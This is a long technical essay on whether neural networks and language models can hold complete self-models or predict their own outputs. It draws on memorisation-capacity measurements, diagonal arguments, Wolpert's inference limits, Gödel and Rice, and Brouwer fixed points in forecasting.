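Fields and colleagues argue in Corollary 3 that adding a component to monitor the others can never make the model complete. However many layers of monitoring a system has, it can receive inputs that it cannot predict. Their proof is about the environment. A system cannot fully determine how its surroundings work, so it cannot predict all their effects on it.

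Extra monitoring units make a network's self-model more complete only to the extent that they repeat information already in the network. In the network with three copied units, the self-model was missing two bits, and two more model units that copy the remaining working units would complete it. But if the new units have activity of their own, which the rest of the network does not determine, they add two bits to the state as well as two to the self-model, and the original two bits are still missing.

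Fields and colleagues also apply Theorem 1 to a neural network in training, where a switch alternates between processing examples and updating the weights. They argue that no part of the network can access its overall architecture or the function it computes, and that the network cannot represent whether it is in training. In their view, a signal indicating the mode would not help, because its value would never change within a mode.

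Their claim about training is doubtful, since whether a network is in training is only one bit. They reach it by assuming that the units process examples only while the weights are fixed, and that the supervisor's input changes the weights without affecting the units. But ordinary training includes forward passes on the training examples. If an input line carried a 1 during those passes and a 0 after training, the network's activations could differ between the two.

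### Incomplete self-knowledge can be accurate

An incomplete self-model can be entirely accurate, so the theorem of Fields and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" in humans and all other systems. To confabulate is to give a false account of something while sincerely believing it. The three model units that copy three of five working units leave out two values, but the three values they hold are always correct (assuming again that copying is instant). If the network reported only those three values, it would never be wrong. It would make errors if it also guessed the other two. If each of the two uncopied units was equally likely to be on or off, independently of the rest, the network would guess both correctly only a quarter of the time.

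Elsewhere in the paper, Fields and colleagues describe their result more cautiously. They accept that systems can have models of themselves, and argue only that a system cannot build or test such a model from its own observations. They infer that self-models must be heuristics that systems learn under supervision from their environment. But a self-model can be accurate even if the system has no way to test it. Developers also train many neural networks with outside supervision. They can record a network's activations, compare them with its self-reports and train it to reduce the difference.

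Fields and colleagues also cite psychological evidence, including work by Nisbett and Wilson. When subjects explained their own behaviour, they relied on shared theories about why people behave as they do, instead of identifying the actual causes. This is better evidence of confabulation than the theorem, but it only concerns people. Correct explanations would not have contradicted Theorem 1, since the cause of one action is far less than a complete self-model.

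### Keeping the self-model in outside memory

A network without enough room for a complete self-model could record its state in outside memory, such as a file. Eight memory cells can hold the values of all eight units, and neither the counting result nor Breuer's theorem prevents this, because the memory is outside the system it describes. But a self-model has to be part of the system and used by it. Once the network reads the file and acts on its contents, the relevant system is the network and the memory together, so its state includes the memory cells.

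The same counting argument applies to this combined system, whose 16 binary parts could form 65,536 states. If the memory only ever holds an up-to-date copy of the eight units, just 256 of these states are reachable. Each has a different reading, so the self-model is complete, but only because half of the combined system repeats the other half. If the memory has four more cells for other notes, and these can vary independently, 4,096 states are reachable, and each reading of the eight copied cells matches 16 of them.

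The network's activations change as it reads the file, so the file has to change with them or it will describe an earlier state. The network also can't load the whole record into a smaller group of units at once. With three model units, it can load only three of the eight values at a time, and has to overwrite them to load others. A file can therefore give the network access to any detail of an earlier state, but only a few bits at a time.

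## How much of itself could a language model store or report?

Researchers have now measured enough in language models to make rough numerical estimates for the counting argument. The main obstacle differs between the weights and the activations.

### How much a weight can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies containing facts such as each person's birth date, university and employer. Because they chose the facts at random, they knew how many bits the facts contained, and a model could not infer a fact it had not stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per weight.

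Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of random tokens instead. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives each correct token a probability of one half, someone using its predictions can encode the sequence in 64 bits, so the model must have stored the other 640. As the researchers added more sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. This is a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

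Other results vary with the task and the length of training. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained all the weights of a small model on random sequences. The model stored 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for small transformers that learned random labels. But *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) notes that several recent studies found capacity growing in proportion to the number of weights, at a few bits per weight.

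An apparent exception comes from *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's experiments, the number of facts a transformer could memorise grew exponentially with its width, the length of its vectors. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts, each naming one of 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits in total. The attention and feed-forward layers needed only 4,617 weights for this, or about 150 bits per weight. However, the network also had a table with a vector for every entity, which contained 99% of its weights. Counting every weight, the network stored about 2.2 bits per weight.

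Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Olmo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 32 billion weights, which take up about 512 billion bits at that size. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise about 115 billion bits, less than a quarter of what it would need to memorise its own weights exactly. This is a large extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million weights.

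### Does compression close the gap?

A model might not need to store all 16 bits of each weight, because software can compress weights without loss. The usual format, BF16, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's rough size, as a power of two) and seven for the mantissa (its digits). Most weights are of similar size, so their exponents are predictable. In the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models that *ZipServ* (2026) examined, the three most common exponents cover more than 67% of the weights. The eight exponent bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information. The sign and mantissa offer little saving, since *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found their entropy close to the maximum. An exact copy therefore needs about 10.6 bits per weight, about three times the measured capacity.

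Quantization saves more space by rounding the weights. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) puts the minimum for a floating-point weight at about 4.67 bits, with one bit left for the mantissa, but other formats go lower. Morris and colleagues mention work in which models remained useful with fewer than 2 bits per weight. A network that can store 3.6 bits per weight has room for a copy of its own weights at that precision, though the copy would describe a similar network rather than the one that stores it.

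Developers could round the network's own weights, so that the coarse copy becomes exact, but rounding can reduce how much the network stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained models to 8 bits per weight, the models kept their 2 bits of knowledge per weight. Rounding to 4 bits per weight reduced the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per weight.

Morris and colleagues prove that a model cannot memorise more information than its weights contain. Compressing the weights reduces the amount to be memorised, but it also lowers this limit. For a model to memorise its own weights, all the information in them would have to be retrievable from its outputs. In the measurements above, the retrievable share is 22% for 16-bit weights, 25% for 8-bit weights and 18% for 4-bit weights. The share for 16-bit weights rises to about a third if each weight contains only 10.6 bits of information.

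The weights would also have to be a fixed point, meaning that a model with those weights would recall exactly those weights. Training a model to recall its weights changes them, so the values it has to recall change too, as happened with Chang and Lipson's neural network quine. No theorem rules out a language model that meets both conditions, but ordinary training is not designed to produce either.

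Freezing the model would keep its weights from changing while extra weights were trained to recall them. Tan and colleagues studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, and found that they store 2 to 3.4 bits per weight. Suppose someone trained an adapter to recall the 2.2 million weights of the small model in that study. If each of those weights contains 10.6 bits, the adapter would need nearly 7 million weights even at 3.4 bits each, about three times as many as the model has, and it would still not describe its own weights.

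### Writing out the activations

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32B model has 64 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. Counting the stream once after each block gives 64 × 5,120 = 327,680 numbers for every token position. At 16 bits each, they take up about 5.2 million bits.

The model reports by producing tokens. *The COUNT* (2026) lists 100,278 tokens in the vocabulary used with Olmo's training software, so one token carries at most log₂ 100,278 ≈ 16.6 bits. Writing out the stream at one position would take about 316,000 tokens, nearly five times the length of the longest texts used to train the model (65,536 tokens). A 300-token answer could convey at most about 5,000 bits, or a thousandth of that stream. Readable English conveys much less, because a token carries 16.6 bits only if all tokens are equally likely.

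A language model that tried to report its complete internal state in text would fall further behind as it wrote, because each token it writes creates a new position with a state as large as the state at each earlier position.

The count leaves out most of the internal state. Each block's feed-forward layer has 27,648 inner units, which adds about 1.8 million numbers per position across all blocks. The keys and values add another 131,072, although three-quarters of the attention layers can use only those from the latest 4,096 tokens. All these figures are for one position, and a conversation of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 positions.

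### Size is not information

These figures measure the size of the state, which can be far greater than its information content, partly because of the number format. *LCT* (2026) calculates that a value drawn from a standard bell curve and rounded to BF16, a 16-bit format, has 10.46 bits of entropy. At that rate, writing out one position of Olmo's stream would take 206,000 tokens instead of 316,000. Real activations are compressible for the same reason as weights. In one small model, *LEXI* (2026) found at most about 3 bits of information in the eight exponent bits of each activation.

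A much larger saving is possible if the software is deterministic, because the weights and the text so far then determine all the activations. Someone who has the weights can identify the state after a 100-token prompt from at most 100 × 16.6 = 1,660 bits, while the residual streams at those 100 positions take up 524 million bits. Even a text of 65,536 tokens contains at most 1.1 million bits, about a fifth of the raw size of the stream at a single position.

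The length of a complete report therefore depends on what the reader already has. A reader without the weights would need the activations themselves, but one with the weights and the right software needs only the text, which the model could repeat in 100 tokens.

The software matters because the weights and text do not always determine the activations exactly. In some of the Olmo 3 experiments in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), a second run did not reproduce the saved activations within the chosen tolerance. The results depended on the implementation of attention. A likely reason is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. If the order varies unpredictably between runs, the state contains some information that is not in the text. The random choice of tokens does not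 cause this problem, because the chosen tokens become part of the text.

### How much information do hidden states carry?

The text sets an upper limit on the information in a deterministic model's state, but the activations at one position may carry much less. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, estimated how much they carry in Meta's small Llama 3.2-1B model. They fed it 262,144 passages and recorded the vectors in each layer at positions from the first token to the 1,024th. They then trained a second network to turn each vector into a string of ones and zeros and to reconstruct the vector from the string. They also trained it to keep the strings' entropy low, so they could use the remaining entropy to estimate the information needed for the reconstruction. The estimates were accurate on artificial vectors whose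 entropy they already knew.

In each layer of Llama, the estimated entropy rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off. Deeper layers carried more information and levelled off later. Cho and colleagues infer that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. This inference may be too strong, because their reconstructions are approximate. Small differences between activations could still distinguish long texts after the estimated entropy has stopped rising.

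More text can even reduce the information at a given position. In another experiment, the model had to classify the sentiment of a sentence after seeing worked examples. With more examples, the vector at the last token had lower entropy, although it contained just as many numbers. Cho and colleagues suggest that the examples help the model remove information irrelevant to the task.

### Why having the prompt is not knowing the state

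Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains for a reader with unlimited computing power. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so they add no information once the number is known, but a person given the number still has to work them out. Similarly, a prompt determines the value of every unit in Olmo's 40th block, but finding one of those values requires running the computation up to that block.

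An observer with the network's weights can recover its whole state from a record of the text, and a complete self-model must make the same recovery possible. But the record is not a self-model, because the network uses its prompt as information about the text, not about its own activations. To use the record as a self-model, the network would have to work out what its own layers do with the text.

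A language model has no built-in way to simulate itself. To write out the arithmetic, it would need its own weights, and it could recall only a fraction of them at best. An agent with access to the weights could run a copy as a separate program, though this would take time. It could read only a few of the copy's activations at once, as with any outside memory.

The architecture also limits what the model can read from its earlier computation. Attention in each block uses keys and values computed from the stream that enters that block, so later positions cannot read the stream that leaves the last block. That final vector affects later positions only through the token that the software selects. In Olmo 3 32B, the vector takes up 81,920 bits, and the token carries at most 16.6 bits.

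Even information that reaches the right position may not affect the answer. Rubin and colleagues showed Olmo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations for one of them, and asked it which one. The text was the same whichever sentence they chose, so the prompt did not contain the answer. The answer was only log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, which fits easily into one token.

Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, a linear probe could identify the altered sentence from the activations at the final position 98.3% of the time. The model itself answered correctly 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The network was the same size at both stages, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the early failures. The released model's accuracy also depended on where the researchers added the vector. It fell to 37.7% when they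 added it after the seventh block instead of the first, although the answer was the same length.

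## Can a network always predict its own next answer?

A forecast of a yes-or-no answer takes only one bit, so even the eight-unit network has room for it. One model unit, M, can hold a forecast of what one working unit, W, will do at the next step. M is on if the forecast is that W will be on, and off if the forecast is that W will be off. But if the connection from M to W has a weight of −1 and W's threshold is −½, W will be off at the next step when M is on, and on when M is off, so the forecast will always be wrong.

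This is the simplest form of the diagonal argument, and it works however M gets its value, whether the other six units calculate the forecast or a programmer sets it by hand. A language model is in the same position if it has to answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Either answer is false, because "yes" means that the answer will be "no", and "no" means that it won't be.

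This argument shows only that M, given what its two values mean, cannot be a true forecast in a network that always does the opposite of what M forecasts. Unlike the counting argument, it does not show that any information is missing, since anyone who knows the wiring can read M and conclude that W will do the opposite.

### Cantor's table

The argument gets its name from a proof by the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor. Suppose four forecasters each predict whether four machines will answer yes (1) or no (0):

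| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecaster 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster 3 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| Forecaster 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

The diagonal, in bold, is 1, 1, 0, 0. Switching every entry gives 0, 0, 1, 1. If the machines give these answers, Forecaster 1 is wrong about Machine 1, Forecaster 2 about Machine 2, and so on, so no row of the table is entirely correct. With four forecasters, counting also shows that some pattern of answers must be missing from the table, because there are 16 possible patterns and only four rows. But Cantor's method identifies a missing pattern, and it also works for infinite tables. He used it to prove that no list can include every set of whole numbers.

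Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, presents a general version that the mathematician William Lawvere published in 1969. It has five ingredients:

- *T* is a set of labels, here the numbers 1 to 4, which label both the forecasters and the machines.
- *Y* is the set of possible answers, here 0 and 1.
- *f*(*s*, *t*) is the answer that forecaster *t* predicts for machine *s*.
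- *α* is a function that turns each answer into a different one, so it has no fixed point. Here it swaps 0 and 1.
- *g*(*s*) is the answer that machine *s* actually gives, which is *α*(*f*(*s*, *s*)).

Suppose some forecaster *t* is right about every machine, so that *f*(*s*, *t*) = *g*(*s*) for every *s*. For the machine with the forecaster's own number, *s* = *t*, this gives *f*(*t*, *t*) = *g*(*t*) = *α*(*f*(*t*, *t*)). Then *f*(*t*, *t*) would be a fixed point of *α*, which has none, so no forecaster is right about every machine.

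Lawvere derived several classical results from this scheme, including Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Yanofsky adds that the changed entries need not lie on the diagonal, as long as every row contains at least one. But *α* must have no fixed point, because if the machines left one answer unchanged, a forecast of that answer could be correct.

Svozil applies the scheme to self-inspection, with *α* as the disturbance that a measurement causes. If every measurement changes the value it measures, a system cannot measure all of its own properties. But copying an activation in a digital network leaves the activation unchanged, so every value is a fixed point of *α* and the proof fails.

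### From Popper to Wolpert

Popper derived his 1950 argument against perfect self-prediction from Gödel's work, according to Takács. He also had a separate argument about precision, described in the London Review of Books' review of his later book *The Open Universe*: tiny differences in a system's starting conditions can have arbitrarily large effects, so no one can say in advance how accurately they need to know the present. This is a problem for weather forecasts. It isn't one for a digital network whose activations someone can copy exactly, though the diagonal argument still applies because it holds even with perfect data.

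In 1960, the physicist Donald MacKay considered an observer who can read a person's brain well enough to predict the person's next choice. He argued that the person is not obliged to believe the prediction, even if it is correct, because believing it would change the brain state the observer used to make it.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, criticises both philosophers' arguments as informal. He also rejects MacKay's claim that no prediction of someone's future can account for the effect of their learning it. Engineers routinely build controllers that do this. Bellman's equations, for example, give the best action at each step, assuming that the controller will also act on its calculations at every later step. This is a good objection to a claim about all predictions, but it does not help a forecaster whose subject is determined to prove the forecast wrong.

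Wolpert's own version covers observation, memory and control as well as prediction. It starts from a set *U* of possible histories of the universe. In each history *u*, an inference device has a setup *X*(*u*), which includes the question it must answer, and a conclusion *Y*(*u*), which is 1 for yes or −1 for no. Each conclusion must occur in at least one history. The question is about a fact Γ(*u*), which must have at least two possible values.

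The device *weakly infers* Γ if it has a reliable setup for each possible value γ. In every history with that setup, the device must conclude 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ, and −1 otherwise. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with three histories:

| History | Setup *X* | Conclusion *Y* | Fact Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
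| *b* | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | −1 | 2 |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?" in histories *a* and *c*. With setup 2, which occurs only in history *b*, it correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 2?" The device therefore infers Γ, even though its answer with setup 2 is always no. This lenient definition makes an impossibility result stronger, because a device that fails to meet it would also fail to meet a stricter one.

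Proposition 1 states that for every device there is some function it does not infer. The proof takes the function Γ to be the device's own conclusion, *Y*. To infer it, the device needs a reliable setup for each of two questions. Any setup works for "Is your conclusion 1?", because either answer is correct. For "Is your conclusion −1?", the device has to conclude 1 exactly when its conclusion is −1. This requires *Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), but neither 1 nor −1 equals its own negative, so no setup gives a correct answer in any history.

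More computing power does not help, because it can only change which conclusion the device reaches, and both possible conclusions are wrong. Different physics would change which histories belong to *U*, but the proof does not depend on which ones do. Wolpert points out that it holds in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and for devices more powerful than any ordinary computer. It holds even if the device's program already contains the value to be predicted, or if the device answers after the event. Adding more devices and an overseer to choose among them also fails, because the group counts as one device with one final conclusion.

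In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says this kind of limit always seemed obvious to him, though he thinks spelling out the assumptions is often useful. The proposition is narrower than the article's title suggests. Each device fails at some question, but Wolpert also proves that for any function Γ there is a device that infers it.

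### What a second device can predict

A second device can therefore sometimes predict what the first cannot. Suppose devices A and B each have two setups, and any setup of A can occur with any setup of B. Wolpert calls such devices distinguishable. The table shows whether their conclusions match:

| | B in setup 1 | B in setup 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A in setup 1 | same | same |
| A in setup 2 | opposite | opposite |

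A can infer B's conclusion because it correctly answers "Is B's conclusion yes?" in setup 1 and "Is B's conclusion no?" in setup 2. But B cannot infer A's conclusion, because neither of B's setups guarantees that B's conclusion will match A's or that it will differ.

Wolpert's second theorem states that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. If devices A and B could, A would have a setup that guarantees its conclusion matches B's, and B would have a setup that guarantees its conclusion is the opposite of A's. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history. The two conclusions would then have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

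Wolpert also derives a probabilistic version. He measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss, and averages it over the two questions, using the best setup for each. If each device has two setups, and all four combinations are equally likely, the product of the two accuracies is at most ¼. Two equally good devices can therefore each reach at most ½, or 75% correct answers. If one device is perfect, the other can do no better than chance.

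The theorem does not apply to devices that share a setup. Two output units of the same network could always give the same answer under one prompt and opposite answers under another. Each would then infer the other, although neither could infer itself. So the theorem allows one part of a network to predict another part's answer.

It also allows a separate monitor to predict an answer that the network cannot predict correctly. However, an outside model is not generally the better forecaster, as the experiment by Binder and colleagues showed. If the network received the monitor's forecast and was built to contradict it, the monitor would be wrong too.

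### Revealed and sealed predictions

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Ismael calls this a counterpredictive device. It is easy to build, and its input completely determines its behaviour.

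Anyone who keeps their prediction to themselves can also predict the box easily. If a third person feeds it a card marked "green", an onlooker can correctly predict that it will flash red. Prediction is difficult only when the predictor has to feed in its own prediction. The predictor then needs to know what it will predict, but learning this changes what it should predict, and this repeats without end. More time and information do not help, because the box always acts after receiving the prediction.

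The argument works only if the prediction reaches the system before it acts and the system is both able and disposed to contradict it. If either condition fails, the prediction can be right. Suppose the box flashes green when it receives no prediction. A predictor can then write "green", hide it from the box and be correct.

In the eight-unit network, setting the M-to-W weight to zero works like sealing the envelope. W then depends only on other units, so M can forecast W correctly if M has the right connections. W might instead contradict M's forecast only while a third unit is on. If that unit is on a tenth of the time and W is otherwise predictable, M can be right 90% of the time.

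The network can contain a correct forecast of W even while W contradicts M. Suppose another model unit, N, uses the same inputs as M, always has the opposite value, and has no connection to W. N then forecasts W correctly at every step. Even if N were also connected to W, W could not contradict both forecasts, because they are opposite and W has only two possible values.

In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) turn these conditions into a design rule for laboratory equipment. They show how to construct an experiment whose result a given prediction program will get wrong. This works for any deterministic program that always finishes by a set deadline, provided the experiment's controller can run it. Using Kleene's recursion theorem, they give the controller a complete description of the experiment,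 including the controller itself. The controller runs the program on this description, gets a forecast of 0 or 1, and sets the equipment to produce the other result.

In the proposed optical version, a single photon can reach either of two detectors, and the controller adjusts the light's path so that the photon reaches the detector the program did not predict. An ordinary computer could produce the same contradiction, which does not depend on quantum randomness.

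Wani and colleagues call a design "Gödel-safe" if it blocks the route from the experiment's description, through the prediction program, to any control that can affect the result during the same run. The equipment may still log the description or use it to set up later runs. Blocking the route removes this obstacle but does not make the predictions accurate. It also limits how the controller can adjust an experiment in response to a forecast, and such adjustments are often useful.

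A language model may or may not have access to its forecast when it answers. If it makes the forecast and answers in the same conversation, attention can carry the forecast to the later tokens. A user could tell the model to name the colour it will choose and then choose a different one, and if it obeys, its forecast will be false. If the model instead answers in a separate conversation, without access to the first, the forecast is sealed, and the diagonal argument gives no reason to expect an error. The argument also doesn't explain an error in a single conversation if the model was not disposed to contradict its forecast.

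### Does the argument refute determinism?

Takács draws the much stronger conclusion that the paradox makes scientific determinism self-contradictory. A counterpredictive device does refute determinism if the term means that some system inside the universe can predict everything and announce its predictions. But determinism usually means that the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at one time fix what happens later. Ismael's box is consistent with this, because its input fixes its output.

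Ismael argues that determinism does not imply that a perfect predictor exists inside the universe. Past events fix a future event only if nothing else interferes, and a system within the universe can never establish that it has accounted for everything. This limit matters less for a small digital network running without outside input, because an observer can list its entire state. Only the effect of revealing the prediction can then prevent a correct forecast.

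### What Gödel's and Rice's theorems add

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. In its modern form, it applies to any consistent system that includes enough arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Every such system has a statement that it can neither prove nor disprove.

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what computer programs compute, such as whether a program ever prints the word "no". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

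The proof for this example uses a counterpredictive device, which is a program that does the opposite of what is predicted. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program will print "no". By Kleene's recursion theorem, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text. If the checker decides that the program will print "no", the program stops without printing anything. Otherwise, it prints "no". The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker exists.

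Neither theorem makes the behaviour of a fixed finite network undecidable. The eight-unit network has only 256 states, so without outside input it must return to an earlier one within 256 steps and then repeat itself. Running it for 256 steps therefore shows whether W will ever turn on. A language model with a maximum text length also has finitely many possible inputs. There are far too many for anyone to test them all, but this obstacle is practical and doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

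A language model with unlimited external memory might work as a general-purpose computer. Rice's theorem would then rule out a single method for predicting the behaviour of every such system, though it would not show that any particular system is unpredictable.

In the draft paper *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, independent researcher Buono (2026) claims that Gödel's result applies much more widely. Buono defines a finite syntactic system as a finite collection of variables, function symbols, rewriting rules and starting expressions, and argues that every such system, if coherent and expressive enough, has a true statement about its own limits that it can neither derive nor refute. The paper applies this to AI systems, legal systems and economic models, and concludes that a finite system cannot originate the theorem that states its own limits.

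An appendix treats a language model with fixed weights as a system of this kind. If the software always selects the most probable token, each possible text has one rule, which adds that token to the end. The rules form a huge but finite lookup table. Buono acknowledges two problems with applying the theorem. A model may contradict itself across prompts, so it is coherent only within a single run. It also probably lacks the required expressiveness, since it has no explicit representation of its own rules from which to construct the self-referential statement. If so, the theorem does not apply to the model directly.

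Buono responds that the limit applies again when a language model works with an external verifier, such as a proof checker. But if the verifier's rules satisfy the conditions of Gödel's theorem, the theorem applies to those rules with or without a language model. It limits which proofs the verifier will accept, not what the network can represent about itself.

The main proof has a more basic problem. Buono states that a program can always decide whether a finite syntactic system can derive a given statement, because it can list all the derivations. The program will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but if none exists, the search may never end. In a consistent system expressive enough for Gödel's argument, no program can decide this for every statement. A program can decide it for a finite lookup table, but such a table is too weak for Gödel's argument to apply.

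The conclusion about originating theorems is also too strong. Buono reasons that a system's rules act on expressions and cannot inspect themselves. But Gödel's method encodes a system's rules as numbers, so the system can prove statements about them. Standard arithmetic can therefore prove a theorem about its own limits, namely that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel statement. It cannot, however, prove that it is consistent.

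## When can a prediction come true although the system reacts to it?

The diagonal argument requires a system that makes every available prediction false. This is easy when a prediction can only be yes or no. But a prediction can also be a number, such as a vote share or a probability, and a system that reacts to such predictions often leaves at least one of them true. Such a prediction is a fixed point of the system's reaction.

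### Public forecasts

Two papers from 1954 used this idea to defend forecasting in the social sciences. Critics doubted that a published forecast could be correct, because people who read it might change their behaviour. The paper by the political scientist Herbert Simon deals with the effect of polls on elections, and *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) deals with the price of a commodity.

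For example, suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a pollster publishes a forecast of *P* per cent, some supporters become complacent and stay at home, so the candidate gets 66 − *P*/5 per cent. A forecast of 60% would be correct if kept private, but publishing it reduces the candidate's vote to 54%. The only correct published forecast is 55%, since 66 − 55/5 = 55.

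*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) gives the general form of the result. If *R*(*P*) is the outcome that follows a forecast *P*, a correct public forecast is a value *P*\* for which *R*(*P*\*) = *P*\*. Such a value exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and *R* is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting lie in making a correct private forecast.

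To calculate *P*\*, a forecaster has to know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that a correct public forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the analysis to economies in which people trade under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy of this kind, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

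### Brouwer's theorem in one dimension

Both 1954 papers relied on a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. In one dimension, it states that every continuous function *f* from the interval [0, 1] to itself has at least one fixed point.

A square with the prediction *p* along the bottom and the response *f*(*p*) up the side, both running from 0 to 1, shows why. The response equals the prediction at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. The graph of *f* starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and finishes on the right edge, on or below it. A curve without breaks must therefore meet the diagonal, and any meeting point is a fixed point.

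The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* = 0 and at most 0 when *p* = 1, so it must equal 0 for some *p* from 0 to 1. Brouwer's full theorem also covers predictions made up of several numbers, such as a probability for every token in a vocabulary.

### Systems that act against their predictions

Suppose a system predicts that it will act with probability *p*, and then acts with probability *f*(*p*). If *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a prediction of 0.9 makes the system act only a tenth of the time, but a prediction of 0.5 is exactly right. Someone who knows that prediction still needs one more bit of information to know whether the system will act this time.

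Now suppose the system acts exactly when *p* is below 0.5. Any prediction below 0.5 makes the true probability 1, and any other prediction makes it 0. No prediction is correct, because the graph jumps from the top of the square to the bottom at *p* = 0.5 without touching the diagonal.

A smooth version of this threshold is

*f*(*p*) = 1/(1 + exp(*k*(*p* − 0.5))),

where a larger *k* makes the drop steeper. This function is continuous for every *k*, and its fixed point is always 0.5. But the system may not find it by the obvious method, which is to make a prediction, see what probability of acting would result, and use that as the next prediction. Starting from 0.6, the method gives:

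| Prediction | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2nd | 0.450 | 0.269 |
| 3rd | 0.525 | 0.910 |
| 4th | 0.488 | 0.016 |
| 5th | 0.506 | 0.992 |
| 6th | 0.497 | 0.007 |

The slope of *f* at 0.5 is −*k*/4, so near the fixed point each correction reverses the direction of the error and multiplies its size by about *k*/4. With *k* = 2, the error halves each time. With *k* = 10, it grows by a factor of about 2.5 at first, and the predictions end up alternating between about 0.007 and 0.993. Repeated correction does not settle at 0.5 when *k* is greater than 4, unless it starts there.

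Two other methods work better. With *k* = 10, the system could move a fifth of the way from each prediction towards the response to get its next prediction, which reduces the error by at least a fifth every time. It could also test the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1, keep the half that must contain a fixed point, and repeat. Ten tests narrow the range to less than a thousandth. Both methods require the system to work out its response to several trial predictions before it commits to one. When a prediction consists of many numbers, the number of trials a search needs can grow exponentially with the number of components.

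### Predictions that make themselves true

A system can also react by conforming to its prediction. If the curve rises as steeply as the *k* = 10 curve falls, there are three fixed points, at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. The system almost never acts if it predicts 0.007 and almost always acts if it predicts 0.993. Either prediction comes true if the system makes it, so the system's behavior depends on which one it makes.

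Palacio-Vera similarly distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run are trackers. In a group of trackers who fully believe a public forecast, the forecast can be correct even if nobody could have made a correct private one.

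If a language model predicts that it will refuse a request, and the prediction leads it to refuse, the prediction is accurate. But this accuracy does not show that the model had any information about what it would have done without the prediction.

### Continuous outputs and top answers

Suppose a network receives, as an activation, a forecast *p* between 0 and 1 of the probability that it will answer "yes". Suppose also that the software samples the answer from the network's output probabilities, so that the network answers "yes" with probability *f*(*p*). The functions inside a transformer are continuous if one ignores rounding, so *f* is continuous too. By Brouwer's theorem, at least one forecast is then exactly right, meaning that *f*(*p*) = *p*.

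If the software always picks the most probable answer instead, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a network's probability of "yes" follows the falling curve with *k* = 10. The software then always picks "yes" for forecasts below 0.5 and "no" for forecasts above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two answers tie, and a fixed rule for breaking ties makes one of them certain, so that forecast is wrong too. The network's weights haven't changed, but the system now has a hard threshold and no correct forecast. Picking the top answer does not always cause this problem. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 whatever the forecast, the software always picks "yes", and a forecast of 1 is correct.

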